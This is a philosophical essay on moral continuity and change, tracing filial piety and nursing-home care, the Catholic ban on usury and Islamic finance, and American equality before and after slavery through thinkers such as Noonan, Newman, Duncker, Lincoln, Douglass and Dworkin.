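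Whether paid care continues the duty, reinterprets it or replaces it depends on why the family pays and what else it does. Suppose a woman moves her father into a home because he needs lifting at night and she can't do it. She visits every week and argues with the staff when they leave him in bed. Her care continues the duty, because she has changed the means, as the wearers of silk caps did, but kept the reverence. If she has also stopped believing that she should obey him or live under his roof, she is reinterpreting the duty, because xiao now requires less of her than it did of her grandmother. The scope of the duty has also changed for women, and in one way it requires more of them, because Communist legislation made daughters and sons equally responsible for their own parents.

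The duty has been replaced when the reason for it has gone. This would be true of a son who pays for his parent's care only because a court could make him, and perhaps also of a society in which people think every old person has a claim on the state, whatever their children do. The care might be excellent in both cases. A good way to tell whether the duty has survived is to see how the child responds when the parent asks to come home. An affectionate or obedient child has a reason to consider the request, even if they have to refuse it, but a child who was only meeting a legal obligation does not.

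Confucius's question to Zai Wo, whether he would feel at ease, is less helpful for judging nursing home care, because discomfort is evidence of love only when there is something to be uncomfortable about. A daughter who feels guilty about the nursing home passes his test more easily than one who is at ease, but the second may be at ease because her father has made friends there and is eating properly again.

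### Is there a common act to compare?

All this assumes that the actions of a mourner in ancient Lu and a family choosing a nursing home in Nanjing can be compared. J. David Velleman's view that each community constructs its own set of possible actions puts this in doubt. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument, people's reasons for acting arise from their need to make sense to one another, so no reason holds independently of a community's perspective. On his view, different communities may address the same basic moral themes, but their answers are valid only locally, and none can be shown to be better from a neutral standpoint.

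Chinese mourning illustrates his point. Zai Wo could shorten his mourning or complete it, but an accountant in Shanghai who stayed at home for 27 months in rough hemp would not be completing his mourning, because his colleagues would think he was ill or protesting. The meaning of entering a nursing home has changed in a similar way within living memory. When only people without families lived in nursing homes, no daughter could place her father in one as an act of care, even if she did exactly what a daughter does today.

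But people seem to manage the comparison anyway. Passage 2.7 relies on the idea of feeding someone, which everyone understands without knowing Zhou ritual. Even dogs are fed, and Confucius's point is that feeding one's parents is not yet xiao. Velleman could accept this and say that the neutral act exists but is not the one people value. That would be a significant concession, though, because we could then ask a Confucian and a New Zealander the same question about whether a child who only feeds their parents has done enough.

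Some people have also lived through these changes. A woman of 80 in Nanjing may have nursed her mother-in-law at home and now be choosing a room in an institution for herself. She can compare the burden each arrangement would place on her children and say which she would prefer. Velleman might answer that she belongs to one community whose stock of actions has grown, and that his claim concerns communities that never shared such a stock. This seems right, but his view then poses much less of a problem for claims of continuity within a tradition, where each generation has known the one before, than for claims about the Greeks and the Callatiae.

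### Relationships and rights

David Wong thinks that different moralities can be true, but his relativism allows comparison between them because they rank many of the same goods. In a morality centred on relationships, the good of belonging to a family or community comes first, and people find much of their own good in doing their part in it. In one centred on rights, the individual has claims that the group may not override. Both include affection for parents and some respect for the individual.

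In *Analects* 13.18, a local ruler boasts to Confucius of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that in his country, upright fathers and sons cover up for each other. The ruler and Confucius could agree that theft is wrong and that a father matters, but they disagree about which consideration should take priority.

Research on moral development offers Wong some support. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg scored people's reasoning about dilemmas on a scale of stages he believed were universal. When researchers used his method in Chinese societies, Bedford and Yeh report, many answers could not be scored, and most of those concerned filial piety. Kohlberg had defined his highest stages in terms of Western ideas about reason and the individual, so a person who reasoned carefully from what a son owes had no obvious place on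 the scale. This shows that the scale was parochial, but not that two different rankings are both correct, since people could reason skillfully from a mistaken one.

Someone who doubts Wong could also explain the difference by circumstances. Where there are no pensions or nursing homes, an old woman whose son puts his career first may go hungry, and even a firm believer in individual rights might tell him to go home. But the same person could tell him to take the job if the state supported her. On this account the two moralities may agree, and the ranking we observe depends on what happens to parents when their children leave. The survey evidence doesn't rule this out, since China's stronger emphasis on the family might be a cause or a result of what the state provides. We could settle the question by asking people once good care is cheap and easy to find. If they still think the son should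 go home, the two moralities differ in their values.

A further difficulty is that the two moralities do not divide neatly by country. Both Lu Xun and the emperor who had Jiang Bo'er flogged were Chinese. The law on visiting parents turns a duty that belongs to a relationship into a right that a mother can enforce against her daughter in court. Wong can accept this, because his claim is about moralities, and a country or a person may be drawn to more than one. He has also argued that Confucians have their own reasons to recognise some rights, since a community needs members who are free to criticise it.

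His account fits affection better than obedience. A daughter in Auckland and a daughter in Nanjing may both want to be near their fathers and to have lives of their own, but weigh the two differently. But if the father in Nanjing tells his adult daughter to give up her plans because he is her father, many people in Auckland would give his command no weight at all, rather than treat it as a lesser good that her freedom outweighs. This is a disagreement about moral content, namely what a parent can demand, and differences in how people rank values do not capture it alone.

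Wong also thinks that some rankings are unacceptable. He holds that a morality has to help people cooperate and suit human nature, and that any adequate one will include some duty to return good for good. This would explain why nearly every society expects children to do something for the parents who raised them. It also gives him grounds to reject Guo Ju's plan to bury his son in order to feed his own mother, since that would leave nobody to feed Guo Ju when he is old.

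## Lending at interest, from sin to ordinary business

The change in attitudes to lending at interest is much better documented than the change in ideas of filial duty, which families mostly made in private and seldom explained in writing. The medieval Catholic Church condemned lending at interest, and theologians argued for centuries about what exactly made it wrong. Catholics today earn interest on their savings without seeing it as a moral question. Because the arguments survive, we can check whether people kept the value behind the ban after they dropped the ban itself.

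### Why profit on a loan was a sin

In *Development in Moral Doctrine* (1993), John T. Noonan, an American judge who wrote several histories of Catholic teaching, dates the height of the Catholic ban on lending at interest to about 1150 to 1550. In those centuries, he writes, anyone who sought, received or even hoped for any profit on a loan, however small, committed usury, a mortal sin. Three ecumenical councils upheld the ban, including the Council of Vienne (1311–12), which declared that anyone who stubbornly denied that usury was a sin should be punished as a heretic.

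Part of the case against charging interest came from scripture. In Luke's Gospel, Jesus tells his followers to lend "hoping nothing thereby", and Pope Urban III treated this as a command. The law of Moses forbade Israelites to charge one another interest but let them charge foreigners. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argued that Christians must treat everyone as a brother, which extended the ban to all borrowers.

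Aquinas also argued from the nature of money. The owner of a house can charge rent because a tenant uses the house without using it up. Drinking wine consumes it, so a merchant who sold a bottle and then charged extra for drinking it would be charging twice. Aquinas thought money was like wine, since people use it by spending it. A borrower who returns the same sum has therefore paid for everything he received, and any further charge is for nothing. Other writers repeated Aristotle's objection that money cannot naturally breed more money, or complained that the usurer was selling time, which belongs to God.

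Another argument concerned risk. A borrower became the owner of the money and still owed the full sum if his ship sank, so whatever he earned with the money was his. A partner who put money into the voyage still owned his share and could lose it, so Aquinas let him take part of the profit. Medieval Christians were therefore allowed to invest in business if they accepted some of the risk.

### How the exceptions grew

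Even at its strictest, the ban allowed some charges. *Should Money Make Money?*, a Catholic essay that defends the old condemnation, stresses that the Church never simply condemned taking interest, and lists exceptions including *damnum emergens* and *lucrum cessans*. *Damnum emergens* is a loss the lender suffers by lending, for example if he has to borrow elsewhere to repair his own roof. *Lucrum cessans* is a profit he gives up because his money is out on loan. The word "interest" originally meant compensation of this kind.

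Aquinas allowed compensation for a loss but not for a missed profit, because a lender who charged for a missed profit would be selling something he did not yet have and might never get. Later theologians gradually accepted both kinds of compensation. In a trading city, almost anyone with spare money could have invested it, so the exception for missed profit, which at first covered a merchant with a particular deal in hand, could eventually cover nearly every lender.

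Lawyers and bankers also built loans out of lawful contracts. In the "triple contract", to use illustrative figures, an investor might put 1,000 ducats into a merchant's business, expecting to earn about 12% a year but risking the whole sum. In a second contract, the merchant insured the 1,000 ducats, and the investor gave up 4 percentage points of his expected return in exchange. In a third, the investor traded the remaining uncertain 8% for a guaranteed 5%. Partnership, insurance and the sale of an uncertain gain were each lawful, but together they guaranteed the investor 5% a year and his money back, just as a loan at 5% would have. The German theologian Johann Eck defended such a contract at Bologna in 1515. Pope Sixtus V condemned guarantees of an investor's capital in 1586, but many theologians read his ruling narrowly and went on allowing them.

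Noonan places the real change in the sixteenth century and gives several causes. Europe was moving from farming to commerce. Theologians compared disputed contracts with ones they already accepted, and began to take seriously the testimony of otherwise decent Christians who worked as bankers and saw nothing unchristian in it. The Spanish theologian Domingo de Soto argued that "hoping nothing thereby" was not a command. Noonan thinks the most important cause was that theologians began to consider the lender and the opportunity he lost by lending, instead of the loan alone.

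Two centuries later, Benedict XIV restated the old rule in *Vix Pervenit*, a letter he sent to the bishops of Italy in 1745 because of a new dispute there about whether a certain contract was valid. He held that a loan by its nature obliges the borrower to return only what he received. A lender could not excuse a profit by pleading that it was small, that the borrower was rich, or that the borrower would use the money in business. But Benedict accepted that a lender might have a separate ground for a charge, such as a loss, and that people could invest through other kinds of contract. He warned against assuming that such a ground always exists.

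In the 1830s Church officials in Rome told confessors not to trouble penitents who took interest at the legal rate, and the Church's 1917 code of law let lenders charge that rate unless it was clearly excessive. Noonan notes that one can still argue that the old rule stands in a narrow form, which forbids profiting from a loan without a just title (a legitimate ground for the charge). In practice, he says, everyone now assumes the lender has one.

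### Two loans, two acts

The psychologist Karl Duncker argued that one outward act can mean different things in different societies, and he used interest as an example in a 1939 article. He belonged to the Gestalt school, which held that people perceive wholes and that a part gets its character from the whole it belongs to. Ragsdale quotes Duncker's argument at length and defends it in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*.

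Duncker argues that people can condemn lending at interest in one era and accept it in another without a change in values. Relativists cite the condemnation of interest in biblical times and its acceptance today as evidence that values differ, but this follows only if both groups are judging the same thing. According to Duncker, people judge a situation as they understand it, which he calls its meaning, and not the outward transaction. In biblical times most borrowers were in desperate need, so a lender who charged interest profited from their distress. In a capitalist economy a business borrows to make money, and the lender takes a share of the gain. Someone whose values never changed would condemn the first lender and accept the second. Duncker concludes that the opposite verdicts reflect "two different meanings of money-lending each of which receives its specific valuation".

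He then went much further and proposed that the relation between meaning and value is the same everywhere, so that people who understand an act the same way will also judge it the same way. If this is true, there are no fundamental disagreements, and Brandt must have missed something about how the Hopi understood the birds. One example about loans cannot establish the claim, and Ragsdale rightly treats it as a hypothesis that psychologists should test.

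Solomon Asch, an American social psychologist, developed the idea in 1952. He pointed out that relativists share an assumption with absolutists, who think certain acts are wrong whatever the circumstances. Both treat an act as having the same meaning wherever it occurs. They argue as though theirs were the only two positions, and each "rests its case on the failure of the other". Asch argued instead that an act gets its meaning from its relations to everything around it, so moral judgments can vary with circumstances without being arbitrary.

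This is a fair criticism of someone who condemns every payment above the principal without asking what it is for. It is less fair to Aquinas, who held that usury is always wrong but distinguished a loan from a partnership by who bore the risk. An absolutist can define an act by as many circumstances as he likes and still hold that the act, so defined, is always wrong.

Ragsdale's later article, *Relational Determination in Interpersonal and Intrapsychic Experience* (2021), adds that differences in values may be reconcilable if they come from different understandings of a situation. That seems too hopeful, because a creditor and a debtor may understand each other's situation perfectly and still want different rules for when the debtor cannot pay.

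### What would count as a change of meaning

If there are no limits on what "meaning" includes, Duncker's argument can explain away any change. The word "exploitation" shows the danger, because it both describes an act and condemns it. If part of what a loan means to people is whether it is exploitative, then those who condemn the loan and those who accept it will always give it different meanings, and Duncker's hypothesis will be true by definition.

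Ragsdale's example of abortion has this problem. He writes that opponents of abortion generally regard the fetus as fully human and supporters generally do not, so the two sides are judging different acts. But two people can agree on every biological fact about a fetus and still disagree about whether it is "fully human". In that case, calling it "fully human" may just be a way of saying that killing it would be a grave wrong, and the difference in meaning is the moral disagreement itself.

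So anyone who claims that the meaning of a practice changed should describe the change in terms both sides could accept, and support the claim with evidence other than the verdicts it is supposed to explain. For loans, a historian can use account books and court records to find out who borrowed, what they did with the money, what happened to those who defaulted, and what else the lender could have done with the money. None of this requires an opinion about usury. The change should also come before the new verdict, or at least not after it. Most usefully, the explanation should predict what people thought about business loans while the ban was in force, and about loans to desperate people after it ended.

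Duncker's explanation fits business loans poorly, because Church authorities knew about productive loans and condemned profit on them anyway. Italian merchants were borrowing for trade long before 1550, and the ban applied to them too. Noonan writes that the ban "stood astride the European credit markets". Benedict XIV considered Duncker's own case, a rich borrower who would invest the money, and said that the borrower's wealth and plans made no difference.

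The evidence on loans to people in need is mixed. In a letter of 1545, the Protestant reformer John Calvin allowed interest on money that a borrower would use profitably but not on loans to the poor, so at least one influential Christian changed his mind for something like Duncker's reason. Catholic teaching still condemns exorbitant rates. But in 1515 the Fifth Lateran Council allowed charitable pawnshops to charge poor borrowers a little to cover their costs, which was one of the first charges on loans that a Church council approved. Today, few people would call it a sin to charge interest to someone who buys groceries on a credit card because her wages have run out, although her loan is much closer to the biblical kind than to a business investment.

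A different change of meaning fits the history better. As markets grew, lending began to cost lenders the profit they could have earned elsewhere. Catholic Answers' *Did the Church Change Its Stance on Usury?* uses this change to defend the continuity of the teaching. It compares charging interest to removing a man's heart, which would have killed him in the Middle Ages but may now be done by a surgeon to save him. The article exaggerates when it calls investment growth "virtually assured" today, but historians can study the opportunities open to lenders without first deciding whether usury is wrong. Crisis Magazine's *Did the Church Change Its Doctrine on Usury?* similarly argues that only people's understanding of money changed, and that no particular understanding of money was ever part of the doctrine.

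This explains only some of the change. Merchants in Florence and Genoa already had good uses for their money when Aquinas refused to let lenders charge for a missed profit. He did not deny that such profits existed, but he thought a lender could not sell an uncertain future gain. Later theologians disagreed with this view of what justice between lender and borrower allows, so the moral content of the rule changed along with the economy.

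It also matters whose understanding of lending we mean. Wainryb (2005), in *Moral Development in Culture*, reviews research on children and adults in many countries and argues that people within one culture commonly disagree about what its practices mean, particularly when some have more power than others. A banker in 1500 may have considered a loan at interest an ordinary service while his debtor considered it extortion. A historian who says that the meaning of lending changed may have noticed only that the bankers' view became dominant.

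Some people who understand modern finance still reject interest. Maslo (2022), an economist in Prague, argues that usury is not a real exchange, because the two sides do not give equal value, and that it is not voluntary. He concludes that the state must not enforce such contracts. His argument uses economists' standard tools for analysing borrowing and saving. Duncker could reply that Maslo must still see something different in the transaction, but if dissent alone is taken to show that someone sees the act differently, the hypothesis cannot be tested.

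### Newman's seven tests

John Henry Newman, an English theologian, faced a similar problem with doctrine in general. As an Anglican drawn to the Catholic Church, he had to explain why its teaching looked so different from that of the early Christians. In *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* (1845), published the year he converted, he admitted that the teaching had changed and proposed seven tests for telling a genuine development from a corruption. He was thinking of doctrines such as the Trinity and, as Noonan pointed out in the magazine *America*, did not address the development of moral doctrine. Applying the tests to interest therefore goes beyond his own use of them.

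| Test | What Newman asks | Applied to interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preservation of type | Is it still the same kind of thing, as a grown bird is the same kind of thing as the chick? | Yes, if the teaching was that lending must be just. No, if it was that lending must be free. |
| Continuity of principles | Do the same principles still govern the teaching? | Yes, if the principle was "no profit without a just title". No, if it was "hope for nothing". |
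| Power of assimilation | Has it absorbed outside ideas without losing its identity? | Theologians absorbed the practice of merchants, but perhaps at the cost of the teaching itself. |
| Logical sequence | Can we trace reasonable steps from the old teaching to the new? | Yes, from compensation for losses to compensation for missed profits. |
| Anticipation of its future | Were there early hints of the later teaching? | Yes. Aquinas already allowed compensation for losses. |
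| Conservative action on its past | Does the new teaching protect the old one? | Not the rule against hoping for a profit. |
| Chronic vigour | Has it lasted and stayed active? | Acceptance has lasted for centuries, but so did the ban. |

The tests of logical sequence and anticipation give the clearest support for calling the change a development, but they are easy to pass. Each step of the triple contract looked sound, yet the result was forbidden. The scholastics wrote so much that a historian can find early hints of almost anything in their work. Aquinas hinted at the later teaching when he allowed compensation for losses, but he explicitly rejected compensation for missed profits, which became one of the main justifications for interest.

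Newman's test of conservative action, that a true development "corroborates, not corrects" the thought it grew out of, counts most clearly against continuity. A confessor in 1300 would have told a lender to give back his profit, and a confessor today would not. Defenders of continuity reply by describing the old teaching more broadly. Cardinal Avery Dulles, reviewing a later book by Noonan in First Things (*Development or Reversal?*), calls the change "a nuancing" of the original teaching, since the Church still condemns unjust interest. *Christian Moral Principles* treats the rule on usury as never having been absolute, which would make the change only an apparent reversal. But according to Noonan, the medieval authorities taught that profit on a loan was contrary to natural law and to the gospel, and they did not present this as a rule for farming societies.

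The tests of type and principle are the most open to manipulation, because the result depends on how someone describes the original. If "just title" can expand to cover whatever lenders currently do, any practice will fit the principle. It is fairer to take the principle from what people wrote before the dispute was over. The Fifth Lateran Council defined usury as gain from something that produces nothing of itself, acquired without labour, expense or risk. By that definition, a bank today may charge for its staff and for the risk of default, and this part of the interest is continuous with the old teaching. Interest on an insured savings account is harder to justify, because the depositor does no work and takes almost no risk. She can appeal to the profit she could have made elsewhere, but Aquinas rejected that argument.

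Newman's tests also leave little room for the possibility that the earlier teaching was wrong. When Noonan turns to slavery, which the Church long accepted, he finds this the hardest problem. The Church's present condemnation of slavery does not corroborate its earlier defence, and few Catholics would want it to. Noonan prefers another passage, in which Newman describes development as a "warfare of ideas" where a leading idea throws off views that conflict with it. This fits the history of slavery much better, but it also weakens the test of conservative action, because defenders of any reversal can say that the leading idea has thrown off a mistake. A teaching that fails the test has changed in substance, but it has not necessarily got worse.

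### The death penalty in 2018

A recent change in Catholic teaching raises the same questions. In August 2018 Pope Francis revised the Catechism, the official summary of Catholic doctrine. The earlier text allowed execution if it was the only way to protect people from an aggressor, but said such cases were now practically non-existent. The new text calls the death penalty "inadmissible" because it attacks the dignity of the person. It cites more effective prisons, a new understanding of punishment, and a growing awareness that people keep their dignity even after very serious crimes.

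The Vatican's doctrinal office said the revision develops earlier teaching without contradicting it. Critics such as the American philosopher Edward Feser think it reverses that teaching, or at least is worded as if it does, because scripture and earlier popes taught that the state may justly execute the guilty. Supporters can answer that Christians have pleaded for the lives of condemned people since the early Church, which would meet Newman's test of anticipation.

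The reasons in the new text support different conclusions. If better prisons made the difference, the Church may value the lives of victims and criminals as it did before, and only circumstances have changed. But if execution attacks human dignity, it did so in 1300 as well. To tell which reason matters, we could ask a supporter of the new text whether a society without secure prisons may execute a murderer who will certainly kill again. A supporter who says yes has kept the earlier teaching, and one who says no has changed its moral content. *Dignitas Infinita*, a Vatican declaration of 2024, says that the death penalty violates human dignity regardless of circumstances. That favours the critics' view that the substance has changed, though it does not show that the change was a mistake.

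### Keeping the rule and disputing the substance

Islamic banks still follow a rule against interest, but people disagree about whether their practices serve its purpose. The Quran permits trade and forbids *riba*, which most Muslim jurists take to include any interest on a loan. The same verse rebukes people who were already objecting that trade is just like *riba*.

The most common substitute for a loan is a cost-plus sale, called *murabaha*. Suppose the owner of a print shop needs a machine that costs 10,000. A conventional bank would lend her the money for a year at 10%. An Islamic bank would buy the machine and sell it to her at a disclosed mark-up, with payment due in a year.

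| | Loan at 10% | Cost-plus sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the bank does | Lends 10,000 | Buys the machine for 10,000 and sells it for 11,000 |
| What the printer pays after a year | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Who loses if the machine is destroyed before the bank hands it over | The bank has no part in the purchase | The bank |
| What she owes if she pays a year late | 12,100, if interest compounds | 11,000, and any penalty normally goes to charity |

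If all goes well, the payments are identical. The economist Mahmoud El-Gamal has criticised much of Islamic finance for this reason. He thinks banks take a conventional product, rebuild it from contracts with Arabic names and charge customers for the extra legal work, while neglecting the purposes of the ban. Critics also note that banks commonly base the mark-up on market interest rates, may own the goods only for a moment, and often have the customer promise in advance to buy them.

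The Pakistani jurist Muhammad Taqi Usmani defends the sale if the bank really owns the goods and bears the risk while it owns them. He answers the point about interest rates by arguing that soft drinks are not forbidden just because the man selling them aims for the same profit as his brother who sells liquor. But Usmani regards *murabaha* as second-best and would rather banks shared profits and losses with their customers.

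Jurists reject some sales that meet the formal requirements. In organised *tawarruq*, a customer who wants cash buys a commodity she has no use for, such as metal, from the bank on credit for 11,000, and the bank arranges to sell it for her at once for 10,000. She leaves with 10,000 in cash and a debt of 11,000. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists from many Muslim countries, ruled against this practice in 2009, though some banks still offer it.

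Whether the printer's purchase honours the ban depends on what the ban is for. If it exists to stop debts from growing when people cannot pay, the sale honours it, because she will never owe the bank more than 11,000. If it exists to stop people from profiting without taking a risk, as the scholastics thought about partnerships, the answer depends on whether the bank takes one. The bank's records would show this better than its contracts, since they would show how long it owned the machine, who paid for the insurance, and whether it has ever taken a loss on goods that a customer had not yet received. If the ban is meant to stop people with money from profiting because others need it, the sale breaks it as much as the loan would. Some Muslims would add that God's command binds them whether or not they know its purpose, so a valid sale is enough.

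## The American promise of equality, before and after slavery

Americans kept the wording of their promise of equality while their practice changed, whereas Catholics who came to accept interest changed the rule itself and argued over whether the value behind it had survived. In July 1776 the Continental Congress declared that "all men are created equal". About one in five people in the new country was enslaved, and many of the signers owned slaves. Many of the Americans who abolished slavery in 1865 with the Thirteenth Amendment believed they were keeping the promise of 1776. If they were right, the founders held the same value but failed to live by it; otherwise, the two generations may have shared little more than the wording.

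### Rival readings of the founders

Chief Justice Roger Taney argued against continuity in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857). Dred Scott, an enslaved man from Missouri, had sued for his freedom in a federal court. Taney held that no descendant of African slaves, even a free one, could be a citizen with the right to sue there. He admitted that the words of the Declaration of Independence "would seem to embrace the whole human family", and that people would read them that way in a new document. But he thought the signers could not have meant this, because declaring Africans equal while enslaving them would have been "utterly and flagrantly inconsistent", and he considered the signers great men with a high sense of honour. He concluded that they must have used "all men" in a narrower sense that everybody at the time understood.

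Taney cited colonial and state laws as evidence. Under a Maryland law of 1717, a free black person who married a white person usually became a slave for life. A Massachusetts law of 1705 ordered a severe whipping for any black person who struck a white Christian. When Connecticut banned the import of slaves in 1774, its legislators said that more slaves would be "injurious to the poor, and inconvenient", which Taney took to mean that they were thinking only of white people. These laws are good evidence of contempt for black people, but they show what the signers meant by "all men" only if honourable people never contradict themselves. Without that premise, the laws are just as consistent with hypocrisy.

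Abraham Lincoln, then a lawyer and Republican politician in Illinois, replied to Taney in a speech in June 1857, printed in the *Collected Works of Abraham Lincoln* (1953). He pointed out that the founders had not made all white people equal to one another, so Taney's reasoning would exclude many white people too. Lincoln thought the signers had meant to include everyone, but considered people equal only in certain rights, including life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, and not in intellect or "social capacity". In his view, they did not claim that everyone already enjoyed these rights. They were setting up "a standard maxim for free society", which people should work towards even if they never fully reached it.

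Lincoln also disputed Taney's history, citing Justice Benjamin Curtis's dissent. Curtis had shown that free black men could vote in five of the thirteen states when the Constitution was adopted, so they were among the people who adopted it. Lincoln's Democratic rival Stephen Douglas offered another narrow reading of the Declaration, that the signers meant only that British subjects in America were equal to those in Britain. Lincoln answered that this reading left out the French and the Germans, and made the Declaration useless once independence was won.

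Alexander Stephens, the vice-president of the Confederacy, agreed with Lincoln about what the founders believed but thought they were wrong. In March 1861 he told an audience in Savannah that Jefferson and his contemporaries had thought slavery "wrong in principle, socially, morally, and politically", according to Emerging Civil War's *Alexander Stephens and the Cornerstone Speech* (2019). Stephens said that their mistake was to believe in human equality, and that the Confederacy had corrected it by basing its government on the superiority of white people, which he called a "great physical, philosophical, and moral truth", as quoted in *Southern Leader Contrasts Union and Confederate Constitutions*. His testimony about the founders carries some weight because a defender of slavery would normally prefer to have Jefferson on his side. But he was also promoting a new constitution, which looked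 like an advance if the founders had been wrong.

Frederick Douglass, a leading abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, honoured the founders but condemned their heirs. In his 1852 speech *What to the Slave Is the Fourth of July?*, given in Rochester, New York, he called the principles of the Declaration "saving principles", then told his mostly white audience, "This Fourth of July is yours, not mine." He accused the country of being false to its past, a charge that makes sense only if the past contained a principle to betray. But he did not simply accept people's claims about what they had inherited. Borrowing a remark from the English writer Sydney Smith, he said that men seldom praise their fathers' virtues except to excuse some wickedness of their own. Slave traders, for example, claimed George Washington as a father, although his will had freed the people he owned.

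By 1860 Douglass had an argument that did not depend on the founders' private opinions. Many abolitionists condemned the Constitution of 1787 as a bargain with slaveholders. In *The American Constitution and the Slave*, a speech in Glasgow, he answered that Americans had adopted its text, not the secret intentions of the men who wrote it behind closed doors. He argued that the text begins "We the people", not "we the white people", and that black Americans were people. He admitted that the government had always acted otherwise, but said that a nation can be worse than its laws. He had reversed his earlier position. Commonplace's *Slaveholders and Their Northern Abettors* quotes him in 1849 as saying that the Constitution's "original intent and meaning" made it pro-slavery.

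Douglass thought that where a law could have a wicked or an innocent meaning, judges must choose the innocent one. He told a story about a Rhode Island law that required black people to carry lanterns after nine at night. Some carried lanterns without candles, and a judge let them go because the law violated natural liberty, although everyone knew what the legislature had wanted. Douglass's rule may be a good one for judges, but historians cannot use it to find out what legislators valued, because its purpose is to defeat bad intentions. His argument shows that Americans had publicly committed themselves to liberty and that black Americans could hold them to it, but not that the framers cared about black people's liberty.

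### Evidence from the founders' own time

Everyone in this dispute wanted to claim the founders' support, so their speeches are weaker evidence of what the founders meant than sources from the 1770s and 1780s. Jefferson's draft of the Declaration attacked the king for keeping open a market "where MEN should be bought & sold" (the capitals are Jefferson's), in a passage that Congress deleted. He used "men" for enslaved Africans in the same draft that says all men are created equal, so Taney was wrong about what the word meant, at least to Jefferson.

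Other people also disputed the view that Taney believed was universal. After Massachusetts adopted a constitution declaring that all men are born free and equal, Elizabeth Freeman, an enslaved woman there, sued for her freedom in 1781 and won.

There is plenty of evidence on the other side. Jefferson enslaved more than 600 people during his life and freed only a handful. The framers of the Constitution protected the import of slaves until 1808 and required the return of people who had escaped. Douglass argued that the second provision covered only indentured servants, because the convention had replaced "servitude" with "service" to exclude slaves. But according to the editors' notes in *The American Constitution and the Slave*, the delegates made this change in a different clause, and "service" in the fugitive clause clearly referred to slaves.

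The founders therefore had no single view. Jefferson seems to have held the value that Lincoln attributed to him, but ranked it below his own comfort and his fear of what freed slaves might do. Some delegates from the Deep South may have meant what Taney said they meant. Lincoln shared Jefferson's value but ranked it higher, while he and those delegates may have used the same words to express different values.

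### Concept and conception

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained how a later generation can disagree with the people who wrote a principle and still be faithful to it. He distinguished a concept, which is a general idea such as fairness or equality, from a conception, which is a particular account of what that idea demands. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagines telling his children not to treat other people unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to cases he has never thought of. If one of them later convinces him that something he considered fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it all along, because he gave them the concept of fairness, not his own conception of it. If Congress did the same with equality, the abolitionists were following its instruction even when they contradicted what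 some signers believed.

The example works because the father is willing to be corrected. Suppose a planter tells his sons to be fair, and one of them argues that this includes being fair to enslaved children. If the planter says he never thought of that and will have to consider it, he has given them the concept of fairness. If he says he obviously meant white people and no argument would change his mind, it is hard to see why his instruction was broader than he says. Under Dworkin's distinction, then, continuity holds only if the signers were open to correction in the same way, and the historical evidence suggests that some of them were.

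In a 1956 paper, the British philosopher W. B. Gallie had already asked how people can use a word so differently and still be arguing about the same thing. He called some concepts, such as democracy and art, "essentially contested" because he thought people would always dispute their proper use. Such a concept stands for a valued achievement with several parts, which people can weigh differently, and it is open to revision as circumstances change. Each side knows that others reject its use of the word and defends that use against theirs. Gallie added two conditions to distinguish a real dispute over one concept from confusion between two concepts with the same name. All sides must trace their use to an original example whose authority they accept, and their competition must plausibly help to develop what that example achieved.

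Lincoln and Douglas fit this description fairly well. Both treated the Declaration as authoritative, and each accused the other of ruining it, though Douglas gave its equality a much narrower scope than Lincoln did. Stephens does not fit, because he understood the founders' equality much as Lincoln did but rejected it as false. However, people can easily meet Gallie's condition about authority insincerely. The slave traders who invoked Washington also accepted an exemplar, and Frederick Douglass was surely right that they had inherited little from it.

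In "Fidelity in Translation" (1993), the American law professor Lawrence Lessig compared the faithful reading of an old law to translation. A translator has to use different words to keep the same meaning. Lessig argued that a judge similarly has to work out what a text meant in its original setting, then find the application that preserves this meaning in the present one. For example, the Fourth Amendment protected people's houses and papers from unreasonable searches, which in 1791 was enough to keep most private conversations private. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone was not a search, because the police had not entered the house. Lessig considers Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent a good translation, since the old protection needed a new application once people talked by telephone. He also thinks that translators should be humble and may not improve a text because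 they dislike what its author meant.

Slavery is a harder case because no development like the telephone had changed the setting. The signers knew that black people lived in America in 1776, as they still did in 1865. But Lessig also counts a change in what people take for granted as a change of setting. So if the signers excluded black people only because of a belief that later readers gave up, a faithful translator could drop the exclusion. If some signers wanted to keep black people subordinate whatever the facts were, a humble translator would have to keep the exclusion. Abolition would then be a new value expressed in old words, and translation could not justify it.

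### Deeper understanding or hindsight

Michele Moody-Adams, who criticised Brandt's study of the Hopi, argues in *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999) that moral beliefs improve when people gain a deeper grasp of moral concepts they already have, and that practices improve when people act on this understanding. A summary in Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) stresses that progress on her view is always local. A society can become more equal by the standard of some conception of equality, but it cannot become better in general. On this account, the abolitionists understood equality better than the founders did and did not need to invent a new value.

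Critics can object that this reads present values into the past. After 1865, abolition looks like what equality had meant all along, but if the Confederacy had won, its historians could have described its cause as a deeper grasp of liberty or self-government, and the equality of 1776 as a youthful error. Stephens had already made an early version of that argument. Moody-Adams therefore needs some standard for calling a later view deeper besides the fact that it won. She could require that people at the earlier time already had their own grounds to accept it. Jefferson had such grounds, and so did any signer who thought that people own the fruits of their labour.

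Jefferson poses a different problem for her account, because he knew for fifty years that slavery was wrong and the practice hardly changed. A post on the blog Justice Everywhere, *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*, questions her assumption that better practices come from earlier moral insights, and the Civil War gives this doubt some support. Many Northern soldiers enlisted in 1861 to save the Union, and emancipation began partly as a way to win the war. Some of these soldiers became convinced that black Americans had a right to freedom only after emancipation had become policy.

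A rival account treats such changes as moral revolutions. Klenk and colleagues report that the philosopher Robert Baker thinks a revolution requires new concepts, or new definitions of old ones, which its supporters justify by criteria that share no common measure with the old ones. This doesn't describe the argument over slavery very well, because Lincoln and Stephens understood each other, and Douglass attacked slavery in the founders' language.

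Baker's account fits what came later somewhat better. In the same speech where he defended the Declaration, Lincoln said that nearly all white people felt a "natural disgust" at the mixing of races. He hoped to separate the races by sending black Americans to Africa. He said a black woman was not his equal in some respects, but was his equal in her right to eat the bread she earned. Most Americans today would call this speech racist. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a book by the philosopher Matthew Congdon, racism is a moral concept that people developed only recently. Lincoln did not have this concept, but someone could have explained it to him using ideas he did have, such as the injustice of judging people by their birth. So a new concept can also help people understand an old one better.

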